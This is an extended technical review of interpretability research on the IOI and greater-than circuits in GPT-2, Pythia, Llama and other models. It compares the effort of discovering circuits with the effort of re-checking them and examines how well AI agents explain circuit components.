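Head 9.9 in one model has no relation to head 9.9 in another, so researchers can't match circuits across models by head number. They can show that a larger model has the same behaviour just by running the prompts, but to show that its heads are arranged the same way, they have to test what each head does and which other heads it affects. Most recent work on larger models instead searches for a small set of edges that preserves the model's performance. Finding one shows that the task depends on few connections, but not what those connections do.

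Both behaviours recur across a wide range of model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. By the end of training, all but the smallest performed about as well as one another on each task. Beyond a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, the two largest models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model and more slowly than the models in between.

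In a more recent test, two larger models did worse on IOI than GPT-2 small. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes IOI as one of four tasks. GPT-2 small got 92% of the prompts right, Gemma-2 2B 83% and Llama-3.1 8B 71%, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 99%. Unlike GPT-2 small's 99.3% from 2022, these figures count an answer as right only if the model generates it. Gemma and Llama probably lose points by continuing with a word such as "the", not by choosing the wrong name.

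### The same kinds of head in GPT-2 medium

The 2022 IOI paper by Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and suggested that its behaviour was more complex. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on this model with 1,000 prompts. They report that all the components of the original circuit are active there too, so the circuit is essentially the same. Like Wang and colleagues, they let the MLPs recompute freely, so the replication has the same gap as the original.

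Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium works differently from the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model favor the correct name. Path patching ranked it as the most important head for the logit difference, ahead of every name mover.

Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model uses the same heads for other tasks. They chose Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Path patching led to a familiar sequence:

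1. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question repeats an earlier word.
2. "Content gatherer" heads bring this information to the final token.
3. Mover heads, mostly the same ones as in IOI, copy a colour into the output.

To check the second step, the researchers stopped three of the content gatherer heads from reading the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

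Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. Four occur only in the IOI circuit (three S-inhibition heads and 19.1) and three only in the other (the content gatherers). The percentage depends on a cutoff at the top 2% of heads in each round of patching, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They point out that the greater-than circuit has almost nothing in common with IOI, which suggests that not every pair of tasks overlaps this much.

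A further experiment is stronger evidence than the overlap. On Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads are active but attend to all the colours about equally, so they give the mover heads no useful signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make this part of the model act as it does in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as the IOI account predicts. The same arrangement can therefore choose between colours as well as names, so "indirect object identification circuit" may be too narrow a name.

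### Pythia models across size and training

GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small come from the same family, so Pythia is a more independent test. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG on the models with up to 2.8 billion parameters to find the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of performance. They repeated this at up to 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training, and scored the attention heads in each circuit for four kinds of behaviour:

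| Kind of head | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Apply the OV copying test from the 2022 IOI paper | IOI |
| Copy suppression | Measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, as for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small | IOI |
| Induction | Measure attention on repeated random tokens | Greater-than |
| Successor | Check whether the head raises the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Greater-than |

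These kinds of heads emerged at similar points in training at every model size. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned IOI. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period, but varied in how quickly they developed and how strong they were.

#### Three links in the IOI circuit

The existence of name movers doesn't show that other heads steer them as in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues therefore used path patching in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters to measure three links. For each link, they calculated

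share = (effect of the identified heads on the receiver) / (effect of all heads on the receiver)

The share was above 70% for the link from name movers and copy suppression heads to the logits. It was generally above 50% for the links from S-inhibition heads to name movers, and from induction and duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads.

The test for S-inhibition heads was fairly strict. Ablating a head's position signal had to lower the logit difference through the name movers, make them attend less to "Mary" and make them attend more to "John". Induction and duplicate token heads only needed an above-average score and a manual look at their attention patterns. When the identified heads account for just over 50% of a link, nearly half of it still comes from heads without a known role. The evidence supports the same broad arrangement in these models, but it is far from a complete account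 of any of them.

The shares stayed level during training even as individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 started to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. In the final circuit, it is labeled an induction head. Other heads took over the name-mover role, and performance did not fall. If heads can change roles within one model, it is better to compare models by those roles than by individual heads.

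The three models whose circuits the papers describe in most detail compare as follows:

| Class | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 15.14, 16.15, 18.5 and others | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Three, including 12.3 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Present | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Present | None |
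| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Present | 2.6 |
| Lowers a name's logit and hurts | 10.7, 11.10 | None reported | 9.1, 9.5 |
| Lowers a name's logit and helps | None | 19.1 | 8.9 |

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model lacks duplicate token heads, but the larger Pythia models have them, so their absence is not a trend with size. Larger models tend to use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for greater-than. Tigges and colleagues think several heads share each function in a larger model, instead of each head becoming more specialised.

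According to Tigges and colleagues, earlier layers in Pythia already predict both names strongly, and the copy suppression heads (last row of the table) then lower the prediction for the name that occurs most often. In the Mary-and-John sentence that name is "John", so suppression favors the correct answer. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers but not the copy suppression heads, so Pythia has a second way to reach the answer, by lowering the repeated name directly. Head 19.1 may do the same in GPT-2 medium. The general rule of dropping the repeated name still holds in these models, but GPT-2 small's method is not the only way to carry it out.

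The copy suppression label needs more support. Heads needed a score of 10% to qualify, while head 10.7 in GPT-2 small scored 76.9%. The axis on a plot of the Pythia-160M scores ends at 0.006, so either the plot uses a different scale or these heads fall below the 10% threshold.

Pythia's consistency is also less surprising than it would be across unrelated models because, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, all sizes share an architecture and training data. They warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

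#### Greater-than in Pythia

The greater-than results are much more limited. The Pythia models acquired the behaviour right after their induction heads formed, and successor heads emerged at about the same time. The successor scores later declined, but performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might be doing the job, each with a larger effect. Successor heads may also not be central to the task, since the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit deliver the start year itself.

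GPT-2 small does the greater-than comparison in its MLPs, but Tigges and colleagues did not track what the MLPs do in Pythia, because nobody has a good general description of it. They also promise a short analysis of the greater-than circuit in an appendix, but that appendix covers only IOI. Their study therefore establishes that the Pythia models show the same greater-than behaviour and have some plausible head types, but not that they use the same algorithm or arrangement.

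### Circuits without roles in models with up to 8 billion parameters

Later studies cover larger models by no longer trying to identify what the heads do. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, searched for an IOI circuit in Llama-3-8B. Ordinary EAP sums an edge's scores over all token positions, so positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel out. Their method scores each position separately and also treats attention between positions as edges.

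To combine prompts of different lengths, they divided each prompt into labelled spans, such as the first mention of the subject. For IOI, they compared spans based on the roles people had identified in GPT-2 small with spans that a language model proposed. They tested the circuits on 500 prompts that Llama answers correctly and counted how often each circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. The position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges than ordinary ones to reach high agreement with the full model.

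In GPT-2 small, the two sets of spans gave similar results, but in Llama the automatic ones scored slightly better. Haklay and colleagues suggest that spans designed for GPT-2 small may not fit how Llama does the task. This may mean that information passes through different positions in the larger model, but the difference in score is too small to establish that. They did not run greater-than on Llama because its tokenizer doesn't suit the prompts.

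There may also be no single IOI circuit in a larger model to compare with the original. Rai and colleagues, who found that circuits for different versions of IOI often fail to transfer in GPT-2 small, ran the same test on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model had seven pairs of variants:

| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
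| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Seven pairs are too few to show a trend with model size. But in all three models, the circuit found for one version of the task does not reliably predict the circuit for another. Anyone claiming that "the IOI circuit" recurs in Llama would therefore have to specify the prompts.

#### Benchmark scores

MIB scores search methods instead of individual circuits. A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With f for faithfulness (0 for the fully ablated model, 1 for the intact one) and k for the share of edges kept, Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

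CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any departure from the model, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang used this protocol to test whether their second-order correction of attribution patching leads to better circuits. For IOI, the results were:

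| Model | Score | EAP | EAP-IG | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | CPR | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| GPT-2 small | CMD | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | CPR | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | CMD | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CPR | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CMD | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

The correction outperformed both other methods on both scores in five of six combinations of model and task, all except IOI on Gemma. That exception is odd because the correction cut the error in estimates for single heads in the same model from 16.5% to 6.6%. More accurate scores for heads evidently don't guarantee a better set of edges.

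None of these numbers shows that Gemma uses GPT-2 small's circuit. A CPR of 3.29 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits' effect is more than three times the full model's, so they are poor descriptions of Gemma. CMD is a better measure of how well a circuit explains the model, but circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges make up 80% of the area it measures. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% on would have a CMD of about 0.034, better than any of the Gemma scores, although its small circuits would be useless. The circuit that people found by hand in GPT-2 small has about 3% of the edges.

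Researchers have since raised MIB scores by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). These techniques improve how circuits are located, but someone would still have to interpret the results.

Zhang and Wang also measured single heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On IOI, five correction steps reduced the error of attribution patching from 19.8% to 3.5%. On greater-than, they report that correction reduced the error from 35.7% to 21.5% in Pythia-410M, from 19.5% to 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and, with a single step, from 7.4% to 0.6% in Gemma-2-2B.

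The greater-than figures may have little to do with comparing years. The paper says it corrupts the prompt by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. In "The war lasted from the year 1732", that token is "lasted" if counting starts at one and "from" if it starts at zero. A note elsewhere in the paper implies that the test patches a two-digit number instead. If the first description is right, the heads that matter in this test may not be the ones that carry the start year. The same doubt applies to the paper's greater-than result for GPT-2 small.

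### The largest model with checked heads

In these studies, Pythia-2.8B is the largest model in which researchers checked what the IOI heads do. Tigges and colleagues left out the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because of the compute they required. GPT-2 small is still the only model in which researchers have checked an account of both the heads and the MLPs for greater-than.

The IOI arrangement therefore has good support in two older model families, with some variation in how the last step works. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the evidence is compatible with the same arrangement but does not test it. The three-link measurement from the Pythia study would test it directly. Researchers could start with Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhang and Wang have already measured which heads matter.

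## What did discovery cost, and what did re-checking cost?

Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit analysis because tracing them would have required too much compute. In GPT-2 small, a search for the IOI circuit can take minutes or even seconds, but it takes a person longer to choose the task, write the prompts and work out what the heads do. Anyone who re-checks the circuit can reuse most of that work, which saves effort but can also repeat the original's mistakes.

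### Researcher time

Total working hours don't seem to be public for any of the original papers. Wang and colleagues' paper has five authors, the greater-than paper has three, and the induction papers from 2021 and 2022 have 25 and 26. These counts can't be converted into hours, because one author may work on a paper full time while another only gives advice. Programme dates don't help much either. Conmy and colleagues thank REMIX, an interpretability programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23, but they did only part of their work at Redwood.

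One member of the IOI team spent an hour thinking about adversarial prompts before finding the ones that repeat the right name. By then, the team had an algorithm that suggested where the model would fail, so the hour covers only the use of a finished account. A researcher who later wrote a critical review of the paper spent about an hour and a half on it, but had already helped the team respond to its peer reviewers. That is enough time to reassess a familiar paper, but hardly enough to run a new experiment.

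Readers can find problems in a paper without running experiments. One peer reviewer had already raised the difference between averaging logit differences and averaging their absolute values. But Miller and colleagues had to run the circuit under many kinds of ablation in 2024 to find out how much was lost in the averages.

Some of the effort behind the IOI circuit doesn't show in the result. Wang and colleagues considered choosing the task a large part of the work, and picked IOI mainly because it is a crisp, algorithmic behaviour and therefore easier to explain. They also made an early mistake by ablating heads with averages over IOI prompts. Those averages still reveal that some name is repeated, so ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do little harm. They fixed this by switching to ABC prompts, which later researchers could use from the start.

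Other attempts at discovery never lead to a published circuit. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall one such project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on causal scrubbing, tried to explain how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He split their predictions into contributions from single words, pairs of words and larger groups, and read a lot of web text to interpret them. He found a mess of small heuristics that he could not describe simply, and never published most of the work. He also remembers putting a great deal of effort into software.

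If discovery includes such failures, a usable circuit takes more effort on average than the IOI project did. Re-checks start from the successes, which may also be unusually easy to check because researchers chose the tasks partly for their simplicity. Greenblatt, by contrast, chose "is" and "was" because the distinction makes up a fairly large part of what a language model has to predict.

### What a checker inherits

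Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as a sequence of steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it and choose a metric.
2. Decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons, and whether to separate token positions.
3. Patch activations repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter.
4. Work out what the remaining parts do.

Researchers go through the sequence again with slightly different prompts or another division of the model until they are satisfied. ACDC automates only the third step. A checker of the IOI or greater-than circuit receives the results of all four, and each of them can pass on an error:

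| Inherited item | In the original work | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two names, or find a later year | The task may be easier to explain than most |
| Prompts | A small set of templates | The circuit may depend on the wording |
| Contrast set | ABC prompts, or start years ending in "01" | Every search misses what the normal and contrast prompts have in common |
| Metric | Logit difference or probability difference | Opposite errors cancel, and harmful components are hard to find |
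| Division of the model | Heads only for IOI | MLPs stay unexplained |
| Code | Prompt generators and patching tools | A bug affects both studies |
| Named hypothesis | "Name mover", "S-inhibition" and so on | The checker looks for these roles and stops after finding them |

Reusing the prompts and the contrast set probably saves the most time. Most search methods need pairs of normal and contrast prompts that match token by token. Seth and colleagues say that building these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. IOI pairs are freely available, and a user of CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' library, can find and evaluate an IOI circuit in four lines of code. When Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG in 2024, they generated their 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 greater-than prompts with the original teams' software.

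Methods that don't need prompt pairs can still inherit a reference set. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, introduced CD-T, one of the two methods in CircuitKIT that run on normal prompts alone. In their own version, the part of a head's output that counts as relevant is

output on this prompt − average output over a reference set

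They write that the right starting point can be subtle and sometimes depends on the task. If the reference set is ABC prompts, for example, CD-T discards the same information as mean ablation, so its agreement with the published circuit is less independent than the lack of prompt pairs suggests.

Some published circuits need work before others can test them. The greater-than paper's diagram includes all early connections into the queries of the middle-layer heads. Conmy and colleagues found that these would make up more than half of the circuit's edges, so they included only the connections from the early MLPs. The 262-edge circuit that they and Shi and colleagues tested is therefore partly a product of this compromise.

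Checking a circuit sometimes requires writing new software first. The researchers who found the circuit for Python documentation proposed specific edges but had no way to test them, so the claim went untested until Conmy and colleagues wrote the software. Re-scoring the circuit was then quick. Its logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so it gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one.

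### Computing time

The cost of an ACDC search depends on the number of edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer *l* has 1 + 13*l* incoming edges, one from the token embeddings and 13 from each earlier layer. This adds up to 10,440 edges for the 144 heads. The MLPs have another 1,014, and the output has 157:

- **Heads as single nodes:** 10,440 + 1,014 + 157 = 11,611
- **Queries, keys and values separate:** 3 × 10,440 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

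The second total matches the figure that Hanna and colleagues give. ACDC runs the model once for each edge it tests, so a full search takes up to 32,491 forward passes. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, however many edges there are. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, which gives the following comparison for one batch of prompts:

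| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | How many times cheaper than ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32,491 forward | 32,491 | – |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 | About 8,100 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 16 | About 2,000 |

If every pass counts equally, EAP's advantage is a factor of about 10,800. CircuitKIT also includes EAP-GP, which Seth and colleagues say takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

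The ratio of ACDC's compute to EAP's grows with model size. By the same count, GPT-2 medium has 231,877 edges, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes nearly three times as much compute. A full ACDC search would therefore take about 20 times as much compute as in GPT-2 small, while EAP would take about three times as much.

Measured times vary far more than these counts suggest:

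| Method | Time | Hardware | Prompts | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues | 8 minutes | One A100 GPU | 50 | One IOI search with heads as single nodes |
| ACDC, same paper | Sometimes several hours | Not stated | Not stated | Searches that kept over 10% of the edges |
| Information flow routes, Ferrando and Voita | 5 seconds | Not stated | 50 | The IOI task |
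| ACDC, Hsu and colleagues | Often hours | One A100 GPU | Not stated | Average over a range of thresholds |
| CD-T, same paper | Seconds | One A100 GPU | Typically 10–100 | Average over a range of thresholds |
| EAP, same paper | Similar to CD-T | One A100 GPU | Not stated | Average over a range of thresholds |

Ferrando and Voita describe their method as about 100 times faster than ACDC, based on 5 seconds for theirs and 8 minutes for ACDC. But they took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper instead of timing ACDC on their own machine, so some of the difference may come from hardware.

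The threshold probably explains most of the gap between 8 minutes and several hours. ACDC starts at the output and works backward through the nodes that feed the ones it has kept. A strict threshold disconnects most nodes early, so their incoming edges don't need to be tested. If the 8-minute search had tested all 11,611 edges, each test would have taken 41 milliseconds, and at that speed the larger graph would take only 22 minutes. A three-hour search of the larger graph averages 0.33 seconds per edge. At that speed, 8 minutes is enough for about 1,450 tests, which is plausible for a search that kept only nine heads.

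Other researchers would also have trouble repeating the 8-minute search, because the released ACDC software supports only the version that separates queries, keys and values.

The average reported by Hsu and colleagues is harder to explain. They averaged over many thresholds, so slow searches with lenient thresholds could dominate the average. But they also say they patched nodes instead of edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, and testing each once would take less than a minute at either speed above. Perhaps they ran the usual edge search and then listed the nodes it had kept. "8 minutes" and "hours" can both be true, but neither is a general running time for ACDC.

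The difference between 5 seconds and 8 minutes per circuit in GPT-2 small matters mainly when researchers need many circuits. Tigges and colleagues examined up to 154 training checkpoints per model. At 8 minutes each, 154 searches take more than 20 hours, and at 5 seconds each they take about 13 minutes. Faster methods have therefore made practical some re-checks that few people would have tried with ACDC.

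None of these times includes the time needed to interpret a circuit. Hsu and colleagues note that CD-T finds a circuit but does not explain it, and that a person still has to tune details such as how many heads to select in each round.

### Six re-checks in order of effort

Working hours for the re-checks are just as scarce, so the order below is a judgement based on how much new work each one requires from the researcher:

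| Re-check | What the checker can reuse | What the checker has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score the circuit | Everything, including the list of heads | Another ablation or metric |
| Re-run discovery | Task, prompts, contrast set and often the metric | A search method and its settings |
| Test on new prompts | The circuit and its proposed algorithm | Prompts, controls and a prediction |
| Test a stricter hypothesis | The heads and their roles | A statement of what each part may depend on |
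| Re-interpret one head | The location of the head | New data, new tests and a new claim |
| Move to another model | The task and the kinds of head to look for | The heads, their roles and their connections |

Re-scoring needs about three forward passes per batch: one for the full model, one to collect the replacement activations and one for the ablated model. Even with all the choices that Miller and colleagues identified, this takes very little compute. Most of the work is turning a diagram into a list of edges.

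Completeness is an exception, because testing it means removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the 26 IOI heads have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. Even at 41 milliseconds per pass, one A100 would take about two months to test every subset on both. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their EAP-IG circuits were complete, but they considered this kind of test computationally demanding and did not know how to choose sensible random ablations.

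A new search also takes little computing by current standards, but a single run is rarely conclusive because ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold, the metric and the replacement values. The checker has to run several versions and decide which to believe.

New prompts are easy to write but harder to make into a fair test. When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts that repeat both names, they also had to find out why the circuit did better than the model, which led them back to path patching and to additional edges. The effort depends on the result, because the check can end if the circuit and the model agree, while a disagreement has to be explained.

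A stricter hypothesis requires the checker to specify details that the original paper left open. The IOI paper had not studied the MLPs, so the team member who applied causal scrubbing to the circuit had to decide which routes through them the hypothesis allowed. He tried two versions, and the stricter one cut the score by more than half. Someone outside the team would have had more trouble making these decisions.

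Re-interpreting a head requires looking beyond the original task. McDougall and four colleagues wrote about head 10.7, and the paper about all 26 heads also had five authors. Equal author counts don't show that the two projects took equally long, but they do suggest that a single head can be a whole project.

Testing a claim on another model can be the quickest or the most laborious of these checks, depending on the claim. Ferrando and Voita also ran their method on OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and found similar information flow routes for both IOI and greater-than. This comparison is fast, but it doesn't establish what the heads in OPT do. To check roles and connections, Tigges and colleagues needed a separate set of tests for each kind of head.

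Even when an automated method works on a second model, much of the interpretation may have to be redone. Franco and colleagues traced individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, the circuits differ mainly by the order of the names, but in Pythia the wording matters more, so an explanation of GPT-2's two groups of circuits doesn't carry over to Pythia.

### When checking becomes discovery

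The early steps in this list leave the original claim unchanged. The work becomes discovery again when the checker has to propose a replacement claim. This can happen at any step, but it is almost unavoidable in the last three.

Redwood Research's work on induction heads involved both discovery and re-checking. The first causal scrubbing experiment was a check, since it tested a claim from elsewhere, the textbook account, and gave it a score of 35%. Reaching 89% required discovery, because the researchers had to notice behaviour in the early heads that the textbook account didn't mention. The 89% was a score for a new hypothesis, which someone else would now have to check. Once the software existed, producing each new score took much less effort than making the observations that suggested the next refinement.

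Showing that an explanation falls short can be valuable even if nobody finds a better one. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood applied causal scrubbing to several published explanations in 2022 and found the scores unimpressive. Together with Greenblatt's own messy results, this made them much more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, and they began to look for other research without needing a better account of IOI or induction first.

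For copy suppression, the check alone would have taken little work. A researcher can find out that the label "negative name mover" is too narrow just by running GPT-2 small on ordinary text and looking at which tokens head 10.7 attends to and suppresses.

McDougall and colleagues wanted to know what the head does instead, and they could reuse very little earlier work to find out. They needed new text, new tests of the head's weights, a new ablation and a new score. They mainly took the head's location and its effect on names from the IOI paper. This saved them a search, but ACDC and EAP have since made that kind of search much less work.

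### Cheap checks and inherited errors

As long as the claim stays fixed, checking very likely takes less work than discovery. Re-scoring the IOI circuit doesn't require repeating the decisions that led to it, and even a new search reuses most of them. Nobody can calculate how much less work checking takes, because the total for discovery is missing. The comparison also depends on whether tool development counts as part of discovery or checking. Path patching, causal scrubbing and ACDC took time to develop, but each check's share of that time falls with every circuit that researchers test with them.

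The more serious objection is that a check may take little work because it skips the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the IOI team had not caught its early mistake and had published a circuit based on averages over IOI prompts, leaving out the duplicate token and induction heads because ablating them seemed harmless. A checker who reused those averages would have confirmed the result. A larger sample or a faster computer would not have helped, because the averages would still have supplied the information that the missing heads normally provide.

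The published greater-than circuit has a milder version of this problem. The original study and the automated searches all used the "01" contrast prompts, so their agreement adds no evidence about how the model recognises the task.

The same applies when researchers test a new method by treating a published circuit as the correct answer. The comparison takes little work because others have already found the circuit, but if the method's result differs, someone has to investigate the model again to find out which is right.

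The objection applies to some quick checks more than others. Miller and colleagues reused the IOI circuit and its prompts but changed the ablation, which was enough to show that the 87% depends on the test. Rai and colleagues kept the general task but changed the wording, which exposed differences that re-scoring on the original prompts would not have found. Both teams deliberately varied something that earlier work had held fixed, which takes more effort than rerunning the original code but far less than starting from scratch.

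It would therefore help if checkers reported which inherited items they changed. A new contrast set for greater-than would require writing one more set of prompts and repeating a search that takes hours at most. The original researchers could also make checking easier. Hanna and colleagues recommend that papers publish a score for every edge in a circuit, so that others can compare circuits by their most important edges without measuring each edge again.

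## Can AI agents do the re-checking?

Re-running an old experiment takes little work, but someone still has to interpret the output. In three studies from 2026, agents did parts of that job. An agent here is a language model that can use tools such as a patching script, read the results and decide what to do next. In two of the studies, agents explained what a circuit's components do, and in the third, an agent audited finished research. The agents often found errors in code and write-ups. They also proposed plausible roles for components but were worse at showing by experiment that the roles were right.

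### Explaining the heads of published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. (Tal Haklay had also led the position-aware search for circuits in Llama.) The agent did not have to find a circuit. It received the list of components and 20 prompts, and had to work out what each component does. It took one component at a time:

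1. Read the latest results, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts.
2. Write several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose new experiments, including activation patching, and write new prompts for them.
4. Repeat until one description seems well supported.

Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without further experiments. The researchers took the correct answers from six published analyses:

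| Model | Task | Published groups | Components to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads (no backup name movers) |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | Eight heads and four MLPs |
| GPT-2 small | Three-letter acronyms | 3 | Eight heads |
| GPT-2 medium | Colored Objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads |

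A second language model, GPT-5, judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published description. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Haklay and colleagues call its results competitive, although it did not consistently match the experts. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results for ten prompts and had it describe the component in a single pass. Letting the agent design its own experiments therefore did not consistently improve the score.

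A run on head 9.9, one of the IOI name movers, shows that the score can miss errors in an agent's explanation. The agent found that the head put more than 80% of its attention on the right name. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that 9.9 finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person as the recipient. In the published account, 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from "John". The agent attributed to one head what several heads do together. This is an easy mistake for an agent that studies each head separately and has no tool for path patching. A judge that must pick the closest of six descriptions would probably still choose "name mover" and count the answer as correct.

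### Memory and a faulty answer key

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by layer and number. It also listed the three correct duplicate token heads, but added two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, gave a less accurate description from memory. For example, it listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and described 10.7 as suppressing the subject's name.

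This kind of memory is hard to notice. During the experiments, Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and it did not use the original paper's terms in most of its explanations. It also made mistakes about a circuit it could largely recite, so an imperfect score does not rule out memorisation.

To test how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed noise into the results:

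shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels and fell substantially when α went above 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence, at least in part. The stability below 0.7 is harder to interpret. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary", then at α = 0.7 Claude would see 0.27 on "Mary" and 0.63 on a random token. If the random token changes from prompt to prompt and "Mary" doesn't, the real pattern may still be visible across ten prompts. But Claude could also need only a hint of the pattern to recall the published role.

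An agent can also guess the right answer without having memorised it. Claude said it did not know the published circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but its outline of how such a circuit would work broadly matched the paper's. A simple task has only a few sensible solutions, and a model trained on a lot of interpretability research can name the likely ones.

The published answers are themselves unreliable. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the preceding token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box task, they examined 40 heads that the original paper describes as fetching the right object, and one of them, 14.13, attended most strongly to that object in only 2% of 500 examples. The IOI answer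 key still describes head 10.7 as a negative name mover that may hedge against errors, so an agent that rediscovered copy suppression would earn no extra credit for the better account.

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. The single-pass system cannot test or revise its first idea, but it gets the same credit as an agent that does both.

### Swapping heads to compare them

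Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output. They swap the QK weights (where a head attends) and the OV weights (what it moves) separately, and calculate

distance = ½ × (√JSD after the QK swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after the swap. They average this over 40 prompts. A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

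(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the head's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group. The averages were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
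| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

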